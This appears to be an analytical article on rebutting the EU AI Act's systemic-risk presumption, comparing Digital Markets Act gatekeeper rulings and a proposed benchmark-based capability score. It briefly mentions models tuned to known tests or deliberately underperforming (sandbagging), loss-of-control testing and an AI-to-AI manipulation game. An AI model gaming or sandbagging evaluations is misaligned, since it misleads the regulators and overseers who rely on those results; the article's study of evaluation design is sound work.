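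Vanschoren would test models in two stages to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would first go through a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated chats with users. Models with low scores and no warning signs would normally need no further testing. The others would go on to more demanding tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, as would any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. A group of experts from several disciplines would decide where to set the limits.

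The study is less clear about how to combine the results. Vanschoren recommends classifying models on "a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, which could mean that a model must show both. But Vanschoren also values safety benchmarks for catching dangerous models that are not among the most capable, which suggests that either could be enough. If both were required, a provider could use good safety results to get a capable model out of the class, whereas if either were enough, safety benchmarks would only bring more models in.

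Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are not ready to be relied on this heavily. Many of the 144 safety evaluations in a survey cited by the study cover only a very narrow aspect of safety, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, but tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test is a game in which one AI tries to persuade another to send it money. Developers have their own safety frameworks but no common standards, so results from different companies may not be comparable. Providers could also tune a model to a known test or have it perform below its ability, and the study calls for stronger protection against both.

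Even a mature safety benchmark might not help a provider with the risk argument, because many of these benchmarks measure how well safeguards work. AILuminate, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A model trained to refuse such prompts will do well, but the Commission does not accept mitigations as grounds for a rebuttal. The provider would have to test the model without its safeguards, and the result would depend largely on what the model can do.

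Some of the other tests also measure capability. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A long time horizon suggests that an agent could do a lot without supervision, but it does not show whether the agent would resist human control. A short time horizon could support a rebuttal, but only as evidence for the capability argument.

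### What changes after the decision

Filing arguments does not suspend a provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model has high-impact capabilities or is presumed to have them because it crosses the compute threshold. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms a classification that was already in force.

If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk, the duties for such models end when the Commission informs the provider, not retroactively. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 1 March, its model crosses the threshold on 1 May, and the Commission accepts its arguments on 1 July. The provider must meet the duties throughout May and June. If the Commission had accepted the arguments in April, the duties would never have applied. Providers therefore have a reason to file early, even though an early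 filing contains more forecasts and fewer measurements.

Acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, or are going to, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection. If the finished model scores far above the forecast, that would probably count as a substantial change. So might a much longer context length or new tools, if the Commission relied on the provider's original plans for them. This gives the Commission some protection against bad forecasts, as long as the provider keeps testing the model and reports what it finds.

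The Commission can accept a rebuttal and still designate the same model later under the criteria in Annex XIII. Those criteria cover more than capability, so a model could lose its systemic-risk classification because of modest capability scores and regain it for another reason.

### Two invented cases

Two imaginary models, Alder and Birch, show how the rules might work. Their developers have the same results from small runs as in the forecasting example, 10% with 10^22 FLOP and either 18% or 22% with 10^23. The best models on the market score 90% on the same benchmark.

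| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Multiple of the compute threshold | 1.2 | 20 |
| Forecast if the larger small run scored 18% | 47% | 68% |
| Forecast if it scored 22% | 66% | 86% |

Alder's provider makes the capability argument before training starts. Its forecast is uncertain, but even the higher figure is 24 points below the best models. The model's compute is also only 20% above the threshold. That is within the 30% error the Commission allows in compute estimates, so it counts little against the model.

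The provider would need to show a similar gap across a broad range of tasks, not just on one benchmark. It would need to test with the tools and context length it expects users to have, and account for any reinforcement learning it plans. If it did, the Commission would have good grounds to accept its argument. If the finished model then scored 52%, the decision would stand. If the provider later added a large round of reinforcement learning and the score rose to 85%, it would have to notify the Commission again, and a new challenge would probably fail.

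Birch's provider is in a much weaker position. Its evidence is consistent with a score as low as 68%, but also with 86%, which is close to the best models' scores. A forecast this wide does not plainly call the presumption into question. The Commission would also consider that Birch will use 20 times the compute threshold.

Suppose Birch's provider had a finished model that actually scored 68%. The Commission would want to know why a model trained with so much compute performed so poorly. It might first suspect poor elicitation, meaning that the test's prompts, tools and settings did not bring out everything the model could do. The provider would need low scores from several well-run tests and an explanation, such as a documented failure during training. A company with a failed model of that size might well prefer not to release it.

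Birch's provider could argue that its excellent safeguards reduce the risk, but the Commission would not accept safeguards as grounds. The provider could also try to show that Birch adds nothing to the dangers of older models, but this would be difficult for a model close to the frontier, especially given the safety tests now available. The Commission would most likely reject both arguments, and the provider's duties would apply from the moment Birch crossed the threshold.

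The capability argument is therefore most promising for models just above 10^25 FLOP. If leading developers keep using more compute and the threshold does not change, more models will resemble Alder, and the Commission will have to judge each rebuttal individually.

### The public record so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission accepting or rejecting a rebuttal. Formal enforcement is recent. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and writes that it now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic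 risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Future decisions may also be hard to see. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would include both models whose providers contested the presumption and lost and models whose providers never contested it. A model whose provider succeeded would not appear. The Commission must give its reasons to the provider concerned, but Article 52 does not require it to publish them. Other providers may therefore have to prepare their arguments without knowing what has persuaded the Commission before.

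## How a similar presumption works in the Digital Markets Act

No decisions on AI Act rebuttals are public, but the Commission has decided several rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The AI Act's rebuttal clause closely follows Article 3(5) of the DMA. Some companies have challenged the DMA decisions in court, so judges have interpreted much of the wording that the two laws share.

### The DMA's thresholds

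The DMA puts extra duties on gatekeepers, large companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. It covers only certain kinds of service, such as search engines, browsers, social networks and messaging apps. A company has to meet three requirements to be a gatekeeper. The legislators expressed these in words but added a numerical threshold for each, and the law presumes that a company over the threshold meets the requirement. The General Court (2024), which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, set them out in its judgment in *ByteDance v Commission*:

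| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service available in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
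| An entrenched and durable position | The user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

The AI Act's presumption works in the same way, but the DMA's user numbers are better evidence that a service is a gateway than a compute total is that a model poses systemic risk. A service with 45 million users is a gateway partly because it has so many users, whereas compute is only an input to a model's capabilities.

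### The two clauses side by side

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company submits its arguments | With its notification | With its notification |
| What it submits | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" |
| What it must demonstrate | That, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | That, "exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risk |
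| The reason it must give | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
| If the arguments are too weak | The Commission may reject them without a market investigation | The Commission must reject them |
| If they "manifestly call into question" the presumption | The Commission may open a market investigation | The phrase is only in the Guidelines, and there is no investigation stage |

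In the DMA, the word "manifestly" is part of the test for opening an investigation. ByteDance pointed out in court that the Commission had applied a higher standard in other cases, when it accepted companies' arguments without investigating. Those arguments had to show "clearly and comprehensively" that the company did not meet the requirements.

The Commission's AI Guidelines therefore use the DMA's wording for when to open an investigation as the test for deciding the whole case. This could help AI providers, because they might win with evidence that would only get a platform an investigation. But the legislators left that wording out of the AI Act while copying much of the text around it, so a court could infer that they wanted stricter proof.

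### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and submitted arguments against the presumptions. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. In court, ByteDance conceded that it exceeded all the thresholds but argued that the Commission should have accepted its rebuttal.

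ByteDance first argued that its impact on the internal market was small. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it had met the financial threshold only through its market value, which came mainly from its business in China. The General Court replied that ByteDance could use its market value to strengthen its position in Europe regardless of where the value came from. But the court also found that the Commission had made a legal error by treating the low turnover as irrelevant. Low turnover could not rebut the presumption alone but could have helped alongside other evidence.

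ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because most of its users were on other social networks too. Its data showed that about 82% of them used Instagram and 77% used Facebook. But more than 65% of the users of every network compared also used two others. If such overlap were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network would be a gateway. The figures also did not show how much time people spent on each network, and young people in particular spent more time on TikTok than on its rivals.

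The same problem could arise with an AI provider's benchmark results. If a model scores only 15% on a very hard benchmark but the best models score 18%, the low score does not show that the model is far behind them.

TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, but it had reached about half their size within a few years. ByteDance argued in court that TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider this comparison because ByteDance had not given the figures to the Commission.

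ByteDance had more success with its argument about advertising. The Commission had called TikTok's advertising revenue irrelevant because the DMA treats social networks and online advertising as separate services. The General Court disagreed, since businesses often use advertising to reach TikTok's users. But ByteDance's evidence was still too weak, because it did not cover businesses that reached customers in other ways, such as by posting their own videos.

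ByteDance's last main argument was that it was a challenger without an entrenched position, since Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos and were growing quickly. The judges rejected this argument because TikTok had also kept growing.

The General Court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024. It did not annul the designation over the Commission's two errors, because neither could have changed the outcome. An AI provider that goes to court would probably also need to show that a mistake in the Commission's reasoning could have changed the outcome, for example that the Commission ignored a benchmark on which the rest of its assessment depended.

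### How strong the evidence must be

ByteDance argued that reasonable doubts were enough to require a market investigation. The General Court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a higher standard, and that a company must call the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". It also held that the Commission could not demand evidence that conclusively rebutted a presumption.

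The company bears the burden of proof, but the judges accepted that it should not have to take excessive or unrealistic steps. ByteDance asserted that it had no ecosystem of connected services like Meta's. The judges thought ByteDance could easily have listed its services and explained how they were related, since it knew them best. By the same reasoning, an AI provider should be able to describe its own model's design and training in detail. It could more plausibly object if the Commission expected it to measure a competitor's unreleased model.

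The evidence does not have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to one of the presumptions. The DMA's legislators explicitly excluded arguments about market definition or efficiencies from a company's conduct. The Commission similarly rules out safeguards as grounds for an AI rebuttal. But the DMA exclusion is in a recital written by the legislators, while the AI exclusion is in the Commission's non-binding Guidelines, so a provider would have a better chance of persuading a court to reject the AI exclusion.

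### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing in May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer also repeated the argument about people who use several platforms. The Commission's lawyer answered that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

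On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and said it requires arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The wide forecast for Birch, one of the two imaginary models, would probably not meet this standard.

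Biondi also interpreted the Commission's power to open a market investigation as a duty to open one before rejecting a company's arguments, if those arguments are strong enough. The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, and it covers only the parts of the appeal that the Court selected. The judgment appears to be pending as of early December 2026.

Schrepel criticizes the standard for having little precedent. In a collection of 1,061 judgments, the phrase "high degree of plausibility" appears only in the ByteDance judgment. Schrepel also contrasts the DMA with ordinary EU competition law, under which the authority must prove its case and companies can submit new evidence in court. This comparison matters most to those who, like Schrepel, regard the DMA as essentially competition law. It is a weaker objection to the AI Act, but an AI provider would also be relying on a standard that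 the courts have interpreted in only a few recent cases.

### Rebuttals that succeeded

In September 2023, the Commission accepted rebuttals for Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without a market investigation. Their user numbers exceeded the thresholds, but the Commission agreed that they were not important gateways. Email shows how a service can have many users without controlling access to them. A business can write to a Gmail address from an account with any other provider. By contrast, the General Court noted that a business can reach people on TikTok only if it has a TikTok account.

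The Commission investigated four other services (Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising) for about five months before accepting the companies' arguments in February 2024.

According to figures Microsoft had submitted, Bing accounted for 3.6% of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge accounted for 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Google Chrome. ByteDance used these cases to argue that TikTok was small too, though it put Bing's share of desktop searches at 10% and Edge's market share at 12%. The General Court was unconvinced because TikTok, at half the size of Facebook, was much larger relative to its competitor than Edge, which was a tenth the size of Chrome.

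An AI provider can learn from these cases to compare its model with the leaders and show a large gap. It is harder to say how large the gap should be, because benchmark scores do not measure size. The provider of Alder, the other imaginary model, might forecast a score of 47% when the best models score 90%. Alder's score would be about half the leaders', as with TikTok, but that could mean it fails at nearly all the difficult tasks. The provider also chooses which benchmarks to report, and a different measure can double the result, as the two sets of figures for Edge show.

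Competitors can challenge a successful rebuttal. The browser company Opera asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision on Edge, arguing that Windows users have to go through Edge to download another browser. The court rejected the challenge on 2 September 2026, finding that the Commission had been entitled to accept Microsoft's arguments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). A competitor of an AI provider would first have to learn that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, which the AI Act does not require the Commission to announce. The competitor would then have to show that the decision affected it directly enough for it to sue.

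### Designation below the thresholds

The DMA's thresholds can also miss a service that the legislators meant to cover. Article 3(8) lets the Commission designate a company that does not meet all the thresholds if it finds, through a market investigation, that the company meets the three requirements. The Commission used this power in April 2024 to designate Apple for iPadOS, its tablet operating system.

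iPadOS had slightly too few end users, but the Commission expected their number to rise, and it had eleven times as many business users as the threshold requires. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in. Apple's other products discouraged people from switching to another tablet, and app developers could not easily give up such a large and valuable group of customers.

The Commission designated iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act even though it had too few users to meet the threshold, but did not designate Edge, which had enough. In both cases, the Commission treated the user count as evidence and based its decision on how the service worked. Annex XIII of the AI Act allows a similar approach.

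### Counting users and forecasting capabilities

A platform company counts its users after the financial year ends. It can then gather evidence about its existing service before notifying the Commission. An AI provider usually files before training, so its best evidence may be a forecast.

This makes the DMA's rule on late evidence hard to apply to AI. The General Court refused to consider ByteDance's new figures because a company must submit its arguments with its notification, and Biondi agreed. If the courts treated Article 52 the same way, a provider that had forecast a score of 66% could not use the finished model's score of 47% to challenge a rejection.

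The courts have good reasons to be more flexible with AI providers. The General Court justified the rule partly by the Commission's need to designate gatekeepers quickly, but the AI Act sets no deadline for a decision on a rebuttal. ByteDance could have submitted its figures on time, but an AI provider cannot submit test results for a model that does not yet exist. However, EU courts normally judge a Commission decision on the facts at the time it was made, so a provider would do better to ask the Commission to reconsider.

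The judges took TikTok's rapid growth as a sign of its importance and refused to judge its size at a single moment. A finished AI model, by contrast, tends to fall behind its competitors, but under the AI Act that expected decline does not count in its provider's favour.

Even user numbers can be hard to count, so a company can contest the count itself as well as the conclusion the Commission draws from it. In June 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service, but upheld the one for its messaging service Messenger. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, the Commission's way of identifying Marketplace's business users had become inadequate after Meta changed the service in 2023. If the Commission disputed an AI provider's compute estimate,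 the provider could likewise contest the Commission's count, for example by arguing that a discarded experiment should not be included.

The Commission had removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, before the judgment, because the service had too few business users, as Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation* (2026) reports. An AI model that has crossed 10^25 FLOP cannot leave the systemic-risk class in this way, because its cumulative training compute never falls.

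### Deciding without a market investigation

A market investigation gives the Commission time to examine a difficult case and hear from competitors and business customers, which is useful when a company's arguments are strong but the Commission cannot yet tell whether they are right. The AI Act has no such intermediate step, so the Commission must either accept or reject the arguments. It can request more information, and it can evaluate a model once there is one to test, but Article 52 does not require it to do either. Biondi reads the DMA as obliging the Commission to investigate when a company's arguments are strong, but the AI Act has no direct equivalent of this obligation for AI providers.

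The Commission could still take several months to decide on an AI provider's rebuttal, but the delay would be a greater burden on the company than under the DMA. A platform has no gatekeeper duties until the Commission designates it, so Microsoft did not have to meet them for Edge during the investigation. An AI provider whose model has crossed the threshold has to meet the duties for systemic-risk models while it waits for a decision.

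Going to court takes even longer. ByteDance got its first judgment in eight months under a fast-track procedure that required it to drop some of its arguments, and the judges refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. ByteDance's appeal has lasted more than two years. Opera waited over two years for a judgment on Edge, and Meta won its case on Marketplace more than a year after the Commission removed the service from its list. Platforms like TikTok last long enough for such a ruling to be useful, but an AI provider might win only after it had replaced the model with a newer one.

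## Measuring high-impact capabilities with benchmarks

AI providers have no agreed measure of a model's capabilities, because the Commission has not yet chosen the benchmarks that Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act refers to. Microsoft, by contrast, could show that Edge was small by comparing its share of browser activity with Chrome's.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, one of the Joint Research Centre (JRC)'s external studies, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose combining a model's results on several benchmarks into a single capability score. They compare this score with that of a reference model, which marks the lower limit of high-impact capabilities. The JRC expects its external studies to inform regulatory work under the Act (*New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025).

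### The missing capability test

Article 51 covers models with high-impact capabilities whatever their training compute, but in practice, which providers must notify the European Commission depends on compute. Under the Guidelines, unless a delegated act adds other criteria, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it becomes the provider of a modified model whose original already had systemic risk. The Commission says in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety and security duties, unless it has designated the model.

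A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission amends or supplements details of a law. Article 51(3) provides for delegated acts that change the thresholds or supplement the benchmarks and indicators. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission proposing or adopting one.

The Commission did not treat a capability test as urgent. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter *AI View* (2026) summarises press coverage of an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. The list included a tentative plan to revise the compute threshold, but the Commission put off specifying qualitative criteria to supplement it. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reported that the criteria for designating models had low priority. The AI Office does track capabilities, and in November it presented the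 Act's Advisory Forum with a review of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Read literally, Article 51 already classifies a model as having systemic risk if it matches the best models, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and Article 52 requires its provider to notify the Commission. The Commission, however, does not expect a notification in this case. A provider accused of breaking the law could cite the Commission's advice, although that advice does not bind the courts.

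Providers above the threshold could also use a standard capability test to contest the presumption. They might not need a score when they notify, because the European Commission says it may consider new information that becomes available after the notification and may set conditions for a later reassessment. A provider that filed only a forecast could therefore send measured results afterwards. The DMA's rule on late evidence would probably not allow this.

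### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a group of experts from several disciplines could help choose the benchmarks. Their selection rules are:

- **Acceptance.** Researchers and companies should already use the benchmark widely. One possible sign is more than 100 citations.
- **Generality.** It should measure general capabilities or cover a skill that the other benchmarks miss.
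- **Room for improvement.** It should not be saturated, which they define as the three most capable models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.
- **Public access.** If providers are going to test their own models, they need every question.
- **Cost.** As a rule of thumb, a test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days.

These rules can conflict. A benchmark needs time to collect citations, and by then models may have mastered it. HumanEval had the most citations of the benchmarks Hobbhahn and colleagues considered, 5,561 by July 2025, but it was also the closest to saturation. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. They therefore suggest that the regulator could keep some questions hidden, but then providers could not run the whole test themselves.

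They propose these six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Saturation, as judged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions on many subjects, choosing from ten options | Possibly close, but not with simple prompts |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Clearly not saturated |
| MATH level 5 | Solve problems from the hardest of five levels | Apparently not saturated |
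| HumanEval | Write short programs | Plausibly saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software, using tools | No judgement given |
| MLE-bench | Carry out machine-learning engineering tasks | No judgement given |

The last two benchmarks test a model as an agent that works through a task in many steps. Because running them is expensive, Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only part of each, such as 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Their worked example leaves out both, so its scores reflect how well models answer questions and write short programs, but not how well they carry out long tasks, which matters a great deal for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

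### Turning four scores into one

For the example, Hobbhahn and colleagues collected results for 33 models on the first four benchmarks. They combined these results using principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few numbers.

With only two benchmarks, the method is easy to picture. Each model is a dot on a chart, with its score on one benchmark along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. Models that do well on one usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's capability score is its position on that line. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same:

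1. For each benchmark, calculate the models' average score and standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average.
2. Convert each model's score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
3. Find the weighted combination of the four converted scores that varies most from model to model.
4. Use the value of this combination as the model's capability score.

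A model with a score of zero is therefore average for this group of 33, and one with a negative score is below average.

The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in the converted scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. A single number therefore captures most of the variation between the models but loses almost a third of it. Together, the three components accounted for 93%, compared with 97% in an earlier study by Ruan and colleagues, who developed this use of the method.

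All four benchmarks have nearly the same influence on the result, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version in which the regulator averages the scores. They think this would lose little accuracy and be easier for people to understand. It would also be easier to defend in court, since a judge can check an average without a statistician's help.

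### Working out a model's score

Hobbhahn and colleagues reduce the method to one formula, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, L its score on MATH level 5 and H its score on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together. Their standard deviation was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 24 for HumanEval, so a one-point lead on GPQA-diamond is larger relative to the spread of scores.

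For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calculation is:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as their reference model, so its score is the capability line. The table compares it with three models whose training compute is known approximately:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 76.3% |
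| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 35.9% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 45.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Score from the formula above | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 1.81 |
| Score given in the study | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 1.83 |

The last two rows differ because the study prints the formula's multipliers and constant to two decimal places but calculates the scores with the full values. The difference is 0.01 to 0.02 for all four models and always in the same direction, so it does not change their order.

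The rounding in the printed formula could still affect a legal decision. With that formula, GPT-4o scores 0.98, just below the 0.99 threshold it is supposed to define. If providers calculate their own scores, the regulator would need to publish the exact formula or round the threshold and the models' scores in the same way.

### The three-step screen

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, because many models are clearly far from the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in three steps, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

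1. Test the model on MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, assume that it does not have high-impact capabilities.
2. Test the rest on GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. The limits are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks on the models that are left, and calculate the full score.

The first step would remove 19 of the 33 models. The study's wording leaves unclear whether the second step removes models that miss either limit or only those that miss both. Llama 3.1 405B scored below the limit on GPQA-diamond (35.9%) but just above the limit on MATH level 5 (45.2%). If missing one limit is enough, the second step removes Llama. Otherwise Llama goes on to the third step, where its score of 0.52 is too low. Llama is removed either way, but in the second case its provider would first have to pay for the more expensive agent tests.

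Nine models score at least as high as GPT-4o, and all nine would pass the first two steps, so the screen saves work in this example without changing any result.

Whether one low result is enough to stop testing could change the outcome for a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a model specialised in science scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and 75% on GPQA-diamond, but only 40% on MATH level 5 and 50% on HumanEval. Its full score would be 1.19, above the threshold. But if one low result is enough, its MATH score would end testing at the second step, even though it did better on GPQA-diamond than any of the 33 models in the study. A regulator worried about biological or chemical weapons would want to keep testing such a model. Stopping only when a model misses both limits would reduce this problem at little extra cost.

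### Capability scores beside training compute

Training compute and the capability score give opposite answers for the three models with known compute:

| | Estimated training compute | Over the compute threshold? | Capability score | Over the capability line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.83 | Yes |

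Llama used more than 11 times as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored lower on all four benchmarks. On GPQA-diamond, it was 19 percentage points behind.

Three models are too few to show how often the compute presumption is wrong, and these three are interesting partly because they are exceptions to it. Compute predicts capability reasonably well when developers use similar methods. Ruan and colleagues found that capability rose steadily each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, but that some model families got more capability from their compute than others. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite training data quality as one reason a compute total can mislead.

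*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that models' knowledge depends mostly on their size, while their reasoning improves when they produce long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, which all work this way, have the three highest scores in the JRC study. A developer can improve reasoning with training that adds relatively little to the compute total, and much of the benefit comes from compute used after release, which the Act does not count.

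Llama is above the threshold, so its provider, Meta, would be subject to the presumption and could offer the model's capability score as evidence against it. But Llama almost equalled GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, and more than half of the difference in their overall scores came from GPQA-diamond, so the Commission could reasonably decide that the gap does not "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

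The presumption does not apply to DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B, and the Commission would not expect a notification for either. Both models came out before the Act's duties took effect, so neither company avoided any duties. A developer that releases a similarly efficient model today could avoid them, unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

### How stable the ranking is

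Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It is 1 if all the pairs are in the same order in both, 0 if half of them are reversed, and −1 if all of them are.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in each score | 0.97 |
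| Random errors of about 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Ten models removed at random | 0.99 |
| Thirty models removed at random | 0.81 |

The 33 models form 528 pairs. About 23 pairs changed order at a tau of 0.91, and about 53 at a tau of 0.80. For random errors of ten points, the study gives two values of tau, 0.72 and 0.82. The second is probably correct, because only it corresponds to a whole number of pairs.

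Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call their analysis preliminary. The results support this conclusion for the overall ranking. The ranking changes little when the regulator uses different models to calculate the weights, and no single benchmark determines it.

But a regulator only needs to know whether a model is above or below the threshold, and Kendall's tau measures agreement across the whole ranking instead. Most of the 528 pairs are models that are far apart, such as o3-mini and a small Llama model, and no reasonable error would reverse their order.

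Small errors in benchmark scores can change which side of the line a nearby model falls on. If each of the four benchmark scores has an independent random error of 2.5 points, the smallest size tested, the capability score typically moves by about 0.13. Mistral Large, which scored 0.94, would then have about a one in three chance of crossing GPT-4o's line at 0.99. Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11, would have almost a one in five chance of dropping below it. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, and seven more wrong answers would put Qwen below the line.

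The regulator could reduce this problem by repeating the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs for most of the question sets. The regulator could also set the threshold where few models score near it. In this data, a wide gap separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78 from Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.34, but GPT-4o is in the middle of a cluster. A third option is to treat scores near the threshold as inconclusive and look at other evidence.

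### The failed test of DeepSeek-R1

The largest error in the study came from a token limit, not random variation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, scored −2.66 and ranked 31st out of 33, while DeepSeek-V3 ranked fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens while it was still reasoning, and the scoring program counted its unfinished answers as wrong.

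R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, which has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. Another reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%. The study does not discuss QwQ, but it warns that there may be other special cases, and QwQ looks like one.

Some scores are also implausibly high. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in their data with statistical estimates, which might explain some of the strange values. They present the table as a demonstration and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

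In a real screen, the mistake with R1 would have ended the assessment at the first step, since R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and the threshold is 65%. A regulator could catch the worst failures by checking for unfinished answers and scores below chance. It could also specify how many tokens a model may use. The proposed test instructions cover prompt style, the number of runs and the randomness of the model's answers, but they set no minimum answer length for the question sets.

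The results for V3 and R1 also raise the legal question of which score to use. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model, even under different names, so V3 and R1 would count as a single model with two very different scores. The highest properly measured score seems best, since the definition concerns what a model can do. The provider would then have to repeat the test when it released a much-improved version.

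### Who chooses the reference model

The formula ranks models but doesn't set the cutoff for the most advanced group. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that to the regulator because it depends on legal, policy and risk considerations as well as technical ones. They call their own cutoff, GPT-4o, arbitrary and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

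The choice makes a big difference to the number of companies affected. In the study's data, the full scores would give these results:

| Reference model | Score | Models at or above it | Companies that developed them |
|---|---|---|---|
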